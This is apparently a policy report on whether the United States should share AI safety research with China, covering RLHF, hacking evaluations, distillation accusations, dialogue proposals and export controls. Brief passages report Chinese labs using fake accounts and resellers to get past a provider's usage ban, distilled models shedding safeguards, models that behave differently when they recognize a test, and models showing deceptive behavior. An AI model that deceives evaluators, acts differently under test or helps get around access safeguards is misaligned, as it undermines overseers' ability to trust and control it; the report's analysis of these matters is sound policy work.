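The first route RAND describes is RLHF, which censors can use as well as supporters of free speech. Anthropic described a similar use of its own model in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), where it said DeepSeek had asked Claude for "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted them for training its own models to steer users away from such subjects.

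In OpenAI's 2022 paper on RLHF, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. But the trained models did worse on some standard tests of reading and translation until the researchers adjusted the method. RLHF mainly made the model's existing abilities easier to use, which is still a large gain for a company selling a chatbot.

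The best reply is that China already has RLHF. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the core method in 2017, and Chinese developers have since improved on the reinforcement learning behind it. In 2024 DeepSeek published group relative policy optimization, which scores several answers to the same question against one another, so a second large model isn't needed to estimate how well the first is doing. American researchers adopted the technique too. Secrecy could still protect newer, unpublished methods.

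### Hacking tests as training material

RAND's second route starts with tests of dangerous skills. A good hacking test gives a model a computer system to break into and checks automatically whether it succeeded. Reinforcement learning also needs a task and a score, so a developer can train a model on the test by running it thousands of times and rewarding the model whenever it gets in. A more realistic test teaches the model more useful skills.

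Designing a realistic test can also involve secrets unrelated to AI. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of estimating the damage that AI hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure. Researchers may need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which few governments would share with a rival.

A Chinese developer could use hacking tests as practice material, which is a strong argument against sharing the hardest ones. The argument is weaker against sharing results, because one government can tell another that a model broke into a system without supplying the test. Some practice material is also already public, including Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions that a Stanford-led group released in 2024. A Chinese developer would gain most from private tests that are harder or closer to real attacks.

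### How interpretability led to cheaper designs

The third route is less direct. RAND says that interpretability discoveries have, in a few cases, inspired more efficient model designs. These designs help developers who are short of computing power, as many Chinese companies are because of export controls, but they don't make a model safer.

The clearest example began with "induction heads", which researchers at Anthropic described in 2022. These parts of a language model look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the word that followed it then will come next. If a text has already mentioned "Harry Potter", an induction head helps the model predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". The researchers argued that this mechanism might explain much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

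Meanwhile, a group based mainly at Stanford was looking for an alternative to attention that needed less computation. Attention is the mechanism a standard language model uses to compare each word with the others in a text, and a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Existing alternatives needed less computation but predicted text less well. To find out why, the group tested them on small artificial tasks, including one based on induction heads. The alternatives were worse at recalling earlier words and comparing words across a text, so the group designed H3 (2022) and Hyena (2023) to fix this. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of IDAIS, co-authored the Hyena paper.

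Hyena matched a standard model's quality using 20 percent less computing power in training, on passages of about 2,000 tokens, or word pieces. Its replacement for attention ran twice as fast as attention at 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of language performance about every eight months. At that rate, a 20 percent saving in computing power equals roughly two and a half months of progress.

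China probably benefited less than the 20 percent figure suggests. That figure comes from a model with about 335 million parameters, when GPT-3 already had 175 billion, and the saving may not hold for much larger models. Researchers had also used recall tasks before anyone described induction heads, so interpretability accounts for only part of the benefit. Alibaba and Moonshot released models in 2025 that combine attention with layers that need less compute, but those layers also draw on many other ideas. The case supports RAND's claim that interpretability can lead to capability gains, but it doesn't show that this gain was large.

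### Would safer AI end up in riskier jobs?

RAND draws a comparison with seat belts to suggest that China would use AI in more dangerous military roles if it were more reliable. This assumes that Chinese commanders would otherwise hold back an unreliable system, but there is little public evidence on how the Chinese military makes such decisions. RAND also fears that wider use could lead to an accident large enough to affect other countries.

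Economists have tested this comparison on actual drivers. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car safety rules had led people to drive less carefully, which cancelled out the lives saved. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that wearing seat belts reduced traffic deaths, with no significant sign that it made people drive more carelessly. Armed forces may behave differently from drivers, but the studies show that people don't always take more risks when they are better protected.

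RAND says that crises caused by autonomous weapons failures could give countries a reason to cooperate. That danger is a reason to share a safety method if the weapons will be deployed anyway, but a reason to withhold it if commanders would use the weapons only because they had the method.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

RAND's argument that a lead of a few months could matter depends on secrecy lasting that long. OpenAI's o1 model is one test of this. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model to reason. Only about four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on several mathematics and coding tests, and published a description of its training. Independent rediscovery might have taken longer, because OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on its models' answers. The methods were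 also mainly about capability, so the case is only a rough guide to safety research.

Miles Brundage and Grace Werner write in AI Frontiers that American export controls slowed China's progress but unintentionally pushed Chinese researchers to use their chips more efficiently. They want the United States to keep competing while it negotiates on shared dangers. They don't think the United States can simply share all safety work and compete on everything else, because in practice the two are "deeply intertwined".

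But withholding a safety method protects a lead only if the method also makes models more capable. If a technique only keeps an AI agent inside its test environment, hiding it doesn't keep Chinese models behind. The argument from a short lead is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the particular method increases capability.

### Hawley's bill to cut research ties

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a much broader ban the day before RAND published its analysis. His *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would bar Americans from doing AI research in China or with any Chinese university, laboratory, company or government body. It would also bar them from sending information about AI research directly to China or receiving it from there. Individuals would face fines of up to $1 million, and companies and universities up to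 $100 million. Violators would also lose their federal grants and contracts.

The research ban makes no exception for safety. An American professor who worked with colleagues at Tsinghua University on keeping AI agents under control would break the ban. The bill would also ban imports of Chinese AI technology, so an American who downloaded a Chinese model to test its safeguards might break the law too. It is less clear how the research ban would apply to a paper posted publicly online, since the author would not be sending it directly to China.

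Hawley was reacting to DeepSeek's success. In his office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), he said that all money and data flowing into Chinese AI would "ultimately be used against the United States". In *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (2025), Gupta and Reddie replied that the bill risked hurting American innovation and technical dominance instead. Hawley was the bill's only sponsor, and it was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2026, according to the legislation tracker LegiScan.

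### What Congress found about joint research

In September 2025, the House Select Committee on China published *Fox in the Henhouse*, a report that identified about 1,400 papers from the previous two years that acknowledged US Defense Department support and involved Chinese partners. The report says more than 700 of these partnerships were with institutions connected to China's defense research. The committee's announcement, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), puts that number at about 800.

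A second report that month, *Joint Institutes, Divided Loyalties* (2025), accused the Chinese Communist Party of exploiting partnerships with American universities to strengthen its military. In August 2026 the committee published an investigation of Harvard that made similar accusations.

The findings support the concern that an academic partnership can benefit Chinese weapons research. But the count of 1,400 papers is not specific to AI safety research, and it doesn't show how much the Chinese military learned from the papers. Published papers are also available to people who did not help write them.

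In 2025 the House included the SAFE Research Act in its version of the annual defense bill. The act would have barred federal research agencies from funding scientists who were collaborating with "foreign adversaries" or had done so in the previous five years. Even taking part in a conference could count as collaboration, according to the University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025). Two university associations objected to the act because the Defense Department's existing reviews of individual projects let Americans work with countries that were ahead in important technologies, including China, according to the American Institute of Physics. Congress left the act out of the final bill that December.

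Republicans tried again on May 14, 2026, when Representative John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, and Senator Jim Banks introduced the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act. Donald Trump was in Beijing at the time, agreeing to talks on AI. In *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research from China* (2026), Moolenaar said universities must not work with Chinese researchers on technology that could be used against the United States. The bill would bar federally funded institutions from joint projects, shared authorship, data sharing and exchanges with blacklisted Chinese organizations, according to Lokmat Times' *US lawmakers push bill to block China from accessing American research funds*.

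The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research, announced a similar rule without waiting for Congress. It planned to apply the rule starting October 1, 2026, according to the University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities*. The journal Science, quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, reported that the ban would cover nearly all Chinese research institutions. The Defense Department had taken similar steps earlier in the year. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily objected to the NSF's ban in *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026).

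The NSF rule depends on the partner, not the subject, so it could end joint work on AI safety along with other joint research. Chinese researchers could still read American papers, but American researchers would lose contacts through which they learn what Chinese laboratories are doing. The former officials Chow interviewed valued government safety talks partly for the same kind of insight.

### The distillation accusations

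Doubts about China's good faith also come from disputes over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when competitors distill those models without permission.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek. Later that year, DeepSeek's researchers told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, which could include text written by other AI systems.

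The accusations became more detailed in 2026:

| Date | Accuser | Accused | Claimed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges with Claude |
| February | Anthropic | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges |
| September | Three US government agencies | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai | Billions of tokens across millions of exchanges |

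Anthropic says that the laboratories got around its ban on customers in China with fake accounts and resellers, and that one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It linked some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The figures for Alibaba come from a letter to senators, which Tom's Hardware describes in *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*.

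The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They called distillation the "core" of the companies' AI strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Both claims are harder to establish than the existence of the campaigns. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how important distillation was to Chinese AI as a whole.

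The dates in the advisory's account of DeepSeek also conflict. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the first versions of R1 and V3. DeepSeek later updated both models, so the agencies may have meant the updates.

Distillation on this scale could still improve models substantially. DeepSeek's R1 paper reported that about 800,000 training examples were enough to make smaller models much better at reasoning. Several of the alleged campaigns involved far more exchanges than that, although not every exchange would be useful for training.

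### How China replied

China's foreign ministry called the September accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength. The companies ABC News contacted did not immediately respond (*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry said developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for it (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). After the accusation against Alibaba, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026).

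The charge of a double standard has some merit. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the line between illicit distillation and normal industry practice is blurry, and that Anthropic had itself settled a copyright case over its training data. But saying that distillation is common doesn't rebut the claim that Chinese companies used thousands of fake accounts to get around a ban.

Measures against distillation have won more bipartisan support in Congress than measures to cut research ties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act 43 to 0 in April 2026, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would create a public list of offenders and allow sanctions against them. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, endorsed it as a way to stop China from using distillation to get around chip controls. In *How to Fix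 the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supported the aim but wanted changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research. In August, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced their own bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*.

### Does distillation strengthen the case for withholding research?

The accusations give the US government a reason to doubt these companies' promises. But the companies allegedly got what they wanted by using American products, so withholding safety papers would not have stopped them.

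Distillation is also an argument for sharing some safety methods. Anthropic says distilled models are unlikely to keep the original models' safeguards, so a Chinese company could copy a model's ability to write attack code without copying its refusal to help criminals. If so, the United States would benefit from Chinese developers having better safeguards of their own.

Safety and secrecy conflict most clearly over a model's written reasoning, which is useful to safety researchers but which OpenAI hid in o1 partly for competitive reasons. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would produce reasoning text for training other models. DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers, using an evaluation tool to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Companies therefore have a good reason to limit public access to reasoning text, although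 they could still show it to trusted safety researchers.

### Which disputes could evidence settle?

*Safetywashing*, a 2024 study led by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, compared models' scores on safety tests with their general abilities to measure how closely safety and capability are linked. More capable models also scored as safer on many of the tests, but not on others, including tests of knowledge useful for making weapons. "Safety research" is therefore too broad a category for a single rule on sharing.

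The study compared finished models, so it doesn't show how much capability a particular safety method adds. A developer could measure that by training the same model with and without the method and testing both versions. Researchers could also estimate how long secrecy lasts by comparing when American and Chinese laboratories first describe the same safety technique. It would be much harder to learn whether the Chinese military would put safer systems into more dangerous roles.

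Even with better measurements, the United States would have to decide how much extra Chinese capability to accept in return for a lower risk of disaster. Sheehan thinks a large gain in safety would justify a small gain in Chinese capability, but Hawley's bill would prohibit Americans from working with a Chinese laboratory even on a method that met this standard.

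## Which kinds of safety work do experts think carry the least risk?

Experts who have compared the options mostly think the safest things for the United States and China to share are procedures and warnings, such as a common format for reporting AI incidents. They are more wary of sharing tests for dangerous abilities, and disagree most about how much to reveal about them.

In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. The study's 22 authors included Yoshua Bengio and researchers at Oxford, RAND and the Carnegie Endowment. They chose four areas of technical safety work in which countries already cooperate or experts have called for cooperation, and assessed each for four risks.

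### Four areas and four risks

The four areas are verification, evaluations, protocols and infrastructure. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a company's safety framework or a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure includes software for running tests and shared computer clusters for safety research.

For each area, the authors considered whether cooperation could make the most advanced AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in a shared system.

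| Area | Makes AI more powerful everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

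No rating is higher than moderate. The authors expect working together on evaluations or infrastructure to be harder, but they don't advise against it.

### Why protocols and verification come out best

Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Two countries can agree on what a developer should do when a model crosses a danger threshold without explaining how either of them built the model. This is even easier if the protocol specifies the result a developer must achieve rather than the steps to get there.

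The main drawback is that states and companies use standards to advance their own interests. Bucknall and colleagues consider such misuse the exception, but they give an example from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, where Chinese organizations pushed through some standards that favored them. Trade rules then gave those organizations a justification for enforcing the standards on foreign companies in China.

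However, protocols carry little risk partly because they pass on little knowledge. If a Chinese laboratory doesn't know how to keep an AI agent inside a test environment, a shared protocol that calls for this won't help it much.

The study rates verification as relatively low-risk because the parties can limit a check to facts they have agreed to disclose. It compares such checks to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly unarmed observation planes over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A check on AI training could similarly confirm how much computing power a company used without revealing its code.

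Inspectors are a bigger problem, because someone who visits a data center to count chips may also learn how its owner protects it. A partner might also hide a flaw in the verification system so that it could later fake compliance. The paper suggests developing such systems in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Joint development would also make both countries more likely to trust the result, as the IDAIS scientists argued in Venice.

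Some kinds of verification carry more risk. Formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification, could reveal properties of a model that its developers didn't know about. In 2025 the authors considered these methods far too undeveloped to use on language models.

Infrastructure has the worst risk ratings because people can use it for almost anything. A computing cluster built for safety research could also be used to train a dangerous model. But partners sharing a cluster could each see some of the other's work, which would make a secret advance less likely. Basic testing software, such as Inspect from Britain's AI safety institute, poses much less risk than shared computers.

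### An incident form and a test for biological weapons

If the two governments designed a common form for reporting AI incidents, it would count as a protocol, and a shared test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would count as an evaluation.

Sharing some safety work could make AI more powerful everywhere. Reporting an incident's date and severity doesn't improve anyone's model. Tests don't directly improve models either, but developers often compete to raise their scores on difficult ones. That is welcome if a test measures how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests, but not if it measures knowledge of pathogens.

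Both countries would report the same facts on the form, but sharing test methods could still help a rival. Running the test well requires prompting techniques that can also improve a product. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their reasoning models. A developer trying to create a dangerous ability could also use the test to measure its progress.

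A blank form reveals no secrets, but a completed one might describe the weak points of a hacked company's network, so the governments would have to agree on which details to leave out. The test would reveal more even before anyone took it, because a question that experts can answer and novices can't may show which step stops most people from making the weapon.

The form offers little chance to do harm because it doesn't give anyone access to an AI system. Bucknall and colleagues also see little danger in writing test questions together, but they are more concerned about joint testing because it can require that access.

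These four risks mostly concern what a rival might do, so they leave out the danger that questions from the biological test could leak to a terrorist group that neither government wants to help.

Running the test in a secure computing environment that hides the questions from the model's owner would make it safer, and the study cites early demonstrations that this can work. The two countries could also reduce the risk by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as whether models make false or biased statements. Chinese and American testers would be especially useful to each other in checking how models behave in different languages.

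Testing whether a model makes false statements and testing whether it can help build biological weapons are both evaluations, but the difference in risk between them is larger than the difference between the average evaluation and the average protocol. An official would therefore learn more by applying the four questions to a specific project than by looking up its area in the table.

The ratings are also the authors' own judgments, made without an experiment or a formula for what counts as "moderate". They don't claim that their four risks are the only ones, and they left the benefits of cooperation for later research. None of them worked at a Chinese institution. A Chinese team might have rated evaluations as riskier, since some Chinese experts fear that joint testing would be used to collect intelligence on Chinese companies.

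### What Chinese and American documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for subjects that already concern both countries. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum also co-led the study by Bucknall and colleagues.

The researchers collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. The documents included laws, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models. Readers fluent in Chinese and English picked out 430 passages and labeled each one with the risk or the method of governing AI it discussed. Two of the researchers then separately rated how far the two countries agreed on each subject and settled their differences by discussion.

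| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; systems are unreliable | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous abilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; red teams; outside audits; registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot projects |

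Evaluations show why agreement was often only moderate. Both countries wanted developers to test models before release, but American documents emphasized weapons and hacking, while Chinese ones focused more on forbidden content. CAICT, the Chinese government-affiliated institute, tested whether models gave out information about hazardous chemicals, but put this in the same category as gambling and pornography. The American approach was to test how much a model would add to what a would-be attacker could already learn from the internet.

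These findings are already dated. Many of the American passages came from Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump has since revoked. China's updated safety framework of September 2025 covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and AI systems that copy themselves beyond human control. The two countries may therefore agree more about dangerous AI abilities than they did in 2024, and less about some of the subjects in Biden's order.

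Working together on a shared concern can still be risky. Both countries worry that someone will steal the parameters of their best models, for example, but neither would show the other exactly how it protects them.

Siddiqui and colleagues matched subjects to different channels:

- The two governments would discuss tests for abilities that threaten national security, and how to keep advanced models away from criminals and terrorists.
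- Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would work on the reliability of commercial products.
- An industry group that develops labels for AI-generated images would bring in Chinese companies.
- Scholars and scientists in unofficial dialogues would compare ways of registering models and of using AI to improve safety.

This plan gives governments the most sensitive subject, dangerous abilities, where Bucknall and colleagues also saw more risk. But the governments would start by agreeing on what to test for and which results should cause alarm, which they could do without exchanging test questions.

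### How much to reveal about testing

RAND is the most cautious and prefers non-technical subjects such as risk-management procedures and incident-reporting rules. Other researchers had already suggested that experts compare what each country has learned from regulating AI. Bucknall and colleagues would classify much of this as work on protocols, so they and RAND agree on the safest place to begin. They disagree about verification, which Bucknall and colleagues rate as low-risk even though it is technical.

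In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a Foreign Affairs article, Knight and Singer (2026) propose that the two countries go further by sharing how they look for dangers but not what they find. Their red teams could compare ways of using one language model to attack another, or of testing agents that browse the web or write code on their own, but would keep their specific prompts private.

The article also applies the rule to laboratory studies of biological risk. In these studies, people with different levels of training try to make a substance under controlled conditions. Researchers measure whether those with help from an AI system work faster or more accurately than those with only published literature. Knight and Singer propose that the two countries compare security procedures and discuss which harmless experiments can stand in for dangerous ones.

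Even discussing test methods could reveal some biological knowledge, because to choose a good harmless substitute for a dangerous experiment, researchers have to know what makes the experiment difficult. Red-team methods also work for any rule, a problem RAND raised about RLHF. A Chinese developer could use the same automated attacks to find prompts that get a model to help with a weapon or to criticize the Communist Party.

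Sheehan accepts more of this risk because he sees more value in the work. In July 2026 he called his approach "AI safety in parallel" because each country would improve safety for its own reasons. He considers ways to test for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or escaping human control, among the most valuable things the countries could share. He acknowledges that working out how to test for an ability can be close to working out how to build it.

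At a Brookings Institution event on October 6, he also suggested discussing how to test models that may behave differently when they recognize a test, and how to build sandboxes (isolated computer environments for running models) that can contain them, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Of these suggestions, sandboxes seem the safest to share, because a stronger sandbox doesn't make the model inside it more capable.

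Sheehan also expects exchanges to show each side how well the other understands a danger. Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they test for a risk, but detailed questions will soon show whether those officials have thought about it seriously. This works only if the discussion is fairly technical, which is an argument against RAND's preference for keeping to general procedures.

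In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), published on the second day of Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also proposed joint discussions of evaluation, along with warnings about major incidents and ways to build confidence over military AI. By September she had expanded her proposal to include a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to compare evaluation methods, testing before release, incident reporting and the classification of risks. She didn't say which details each side should hold back.

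Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, would go furthest. In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (Castro 2025), published in the state-run China Daily, he proposed that the two countries first track incidents and software weaknesses together, then hold joint red-team exercises on advanced models, with strict protection for intellectual property.

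Castro says that none of this requires trust. That is plausible for incident reports, which each side can check against other evidence, but less so for joint exercises on advanced models, where Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could abuse its access. The countries could lower that risk by using an open-weight model that both can already download. They would learn less about the closed American models but could still compare methods.

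### Safeguards inside and outside the model

The proposals also differ on whether to share ways of making a model safer. Knight and Singer would allow discussion of safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block harmful answers and limits on what an agent may do. They would rule out anything that requires access to a model's inner workings, because it could reveal how a company built the model.

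Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, agree with Knight and Singer that the talks should cover best practices for reducing risks. But MacCarthy and Schonander include alignment and methods for keeping models inside safe environments. Alignment methods such as RLHF change the model itself, so their proposal is broader than Knight and Singer's, which they endorse. It is also closer to the Center for American Progress plan to publish alignment research, although MacCarthy and Schonander would share the research in talks between governments.

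Knight and Singer's rule carries less risk, but it would help least with open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer's filters. Most of China's leading models are open-weight, so the safeguards Knight and Singer would discuss don't protect against many uses of the Chinese models that worry Americans.

MacCarthy and Schonander describe the security of open models as an unsolved technical problem that the United States and China should work on together. They would not press China to stop releasing these models, since Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its companies. Castro similarly proposes joint research on preventing people from modifying a model to get around its safeguards. A solution would reduce the danger from criminals in both countries. It would also make Chinese open models more attractive to customers, which Americans who worry about competition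 might see as a drawback.

### Who would take part

MacCarthy and Schonander want delegations of officials and technical experts to meet often to discuss subjects including hacking, weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure. The two sides would exchange information without bargaining, and could contact each other between meetings about urgent problems.

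Knight and Singer would bring in experts who are close to government but outside it, such as members of the China AI Safety and Development Association. They think Britain's AI Security Institute could also help by discussing risk management with each country separately. They add that China must invest more in its own testing for cooperation to be worthwhile. China has begun such testing. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models and found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs of deceptive behavior in several.

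Xiao describes the staffing problem as an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have most of the knowledge about advanced AI, but only governments can make policy or manage a crisis. She wants scientists to meet online or in third countries, where they can disagree openly without fearing that it will affect their future travel. Castro would hold the joint exercises under academic or multilateral arrangements. American universities will find it harder to hold such exercises if the National Science Foundation applies its new limits on work with Chinese institutions.

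Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, argued at the October event that an official dialogue is still important because it shows Chinese participants that their leaders approve. He suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, including information that is already public, and adding to it over time.

| Proposal | Main participants | Most sensitive exchange | What stays out |
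|---|---|---|---|
| Siddiqui and colleagues | Different groups for different subjects | Which dangerous abilities to test for | National security, in talks on product standards |
| Castro | Researchers | Joint red-team exercises | Shared regulation |
| Knight and Singer | Experts close to government | How to run laboratory studies of biological risk | Specific prompts and models' inner workings |
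| MacCarthy and Schonander | Officials and government experts | Alignment and control methods | Chip controls and Chinese access to American models |
| Sheehan | Officials, with unofficial dialogues for less sensitive subjects | Approaches to testing for dangerous abilities | Trading safety measures for chips |
| Xiao | A joint technical working group | Evaluation methods | No subject specified |

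Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander want to separate the talks from chip controls. Xiao instead asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. The Americans' approach assumes that China will discuss safety while the controls continue, whereas Xiao thinks technical cooperation depends on the political climate.

The agreement between these proposals is less convincing than it would be if they were independent. Scott Singer co-wrote both the Foreign Affairs article and the study by Bucknall and colleagues. He and Sheehan work at Carnegie, and MacCarthy and Schonander drew on articles by both men. Support for sharing information about incidents is more convincing because it also comes from Castro in Washington and Xiao in Beijing.

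### Which ideas reached the official agenda

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's November 10 agenda covers warnings about serious incidents, testing before release, and human control. The testing item resembles earlier proposals by Sheehan, Xiao, Knight and Singer, and MacCarthy and Schonander. If Bessent means only testing procedures, the item is closest to Knight and Singer's rule of sharing how to test but not the results.

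The incident channel matches the first step Castro recommended and the emergency contact points Xiao wanted between government agencies. But the two governments have not announced a common definition of an incident, which Bucknall and colleagues suggested.

Bessent's list does not include joint red-team exercises, alignment methods or safeguards for open models. Chinese rules may also limit some of these exchanges. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Beijing has proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, though its ministries say normal international cooperation could continue.

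Verification is also missing, although Bucknall and colleagues rate it as one of the safest subjects. It is probably missing because the governments have not agreed to any limits that would need checking. Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now, and MacCarthy and Schonander don't want the talks to aim for them. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, told the October event that arms control was the wrong framework at this stage. He said the two countries saw the risks differently and lacked the data for such negotiations.

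Some verification research may still be worth starting early. Bucknall and colleagues wrote in 2025 that methods for checking how computing power is used were still at an early stage. If the United States and China wait until they want limits on AI to develop ways of checking compliance, those limits may be delayed.

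## Did positions harden as export controls tightened?

Official positions on sharing safety work with China did not harden as export controls tightened. Joe Biden's administration opened AI talks with Beijing while it was tightening the rules on chip exports. Donald Trump's administration held no such talks in 2025, when it loosened several of those rules. It then offered to compare testing practices with China six days before it tightened the chip rules again in November 2026. Academic contact is the exception, because pressure in Washington to restrict it has grown since early 2025.

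### How the chip rules changed

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most export controls. Its rule of October 7, 2022 cut China off from the most advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100, and from many of the tools for making them. Nvidia then sold China modified chips that stayed just inside the limits. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that the next rule, in October 2023, was meant to further restrict technology that China could use to modernize its military. That rule kept the 2022 licensing requirements and closed loopholes in them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

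Since then BIS has mainly used a measure called total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works with. The A100 scores about 5,000, just above the limit of 4,800 that BIS set in 2023. Nvidia designed a new chip for China, the H20, which scores about 2,400.

On December 2, 2024, BIS added controls on the fast memory that AI chips need and on more chipmaking tools. It also put 140 more organizations on the Entity List, its trade blacklist.

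A week before Biden left office, BIS issued the "diffusion rule", which extended licensing for advanced chips to most of the world. The rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers that accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. It also introduced a control on the weights, or trained parameters, of the most powerful closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. An American company would have needed a license to let a Chinese institute inspect such a model's weights. Open-weight models were exempt.

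Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the diffusion rule. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and intended to rescind it. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, BIS confirmed in May 2026 that an older requirement still applies, so companies headquartered in China need a license for advanced chips wherever in the world they use them.

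The administration also reversed its policy on the H20. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that sales to China would need a license, which halted those sales. In July it said it would grant the licenses, and in August Trump confirmed that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. In September BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed organizations, but it suspended that rule from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). It is unclear whether the later extension of the US–China trade truce, to January 10, 2027, also covers this suspension.

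The largest loosening of export controls came in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licenses to sell China chips comparable to Nvidia's H200. BIS now reviews each application individually if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below a set limit. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they are shipped. The seller must also list any Chinese companies that will use the chips remotely.

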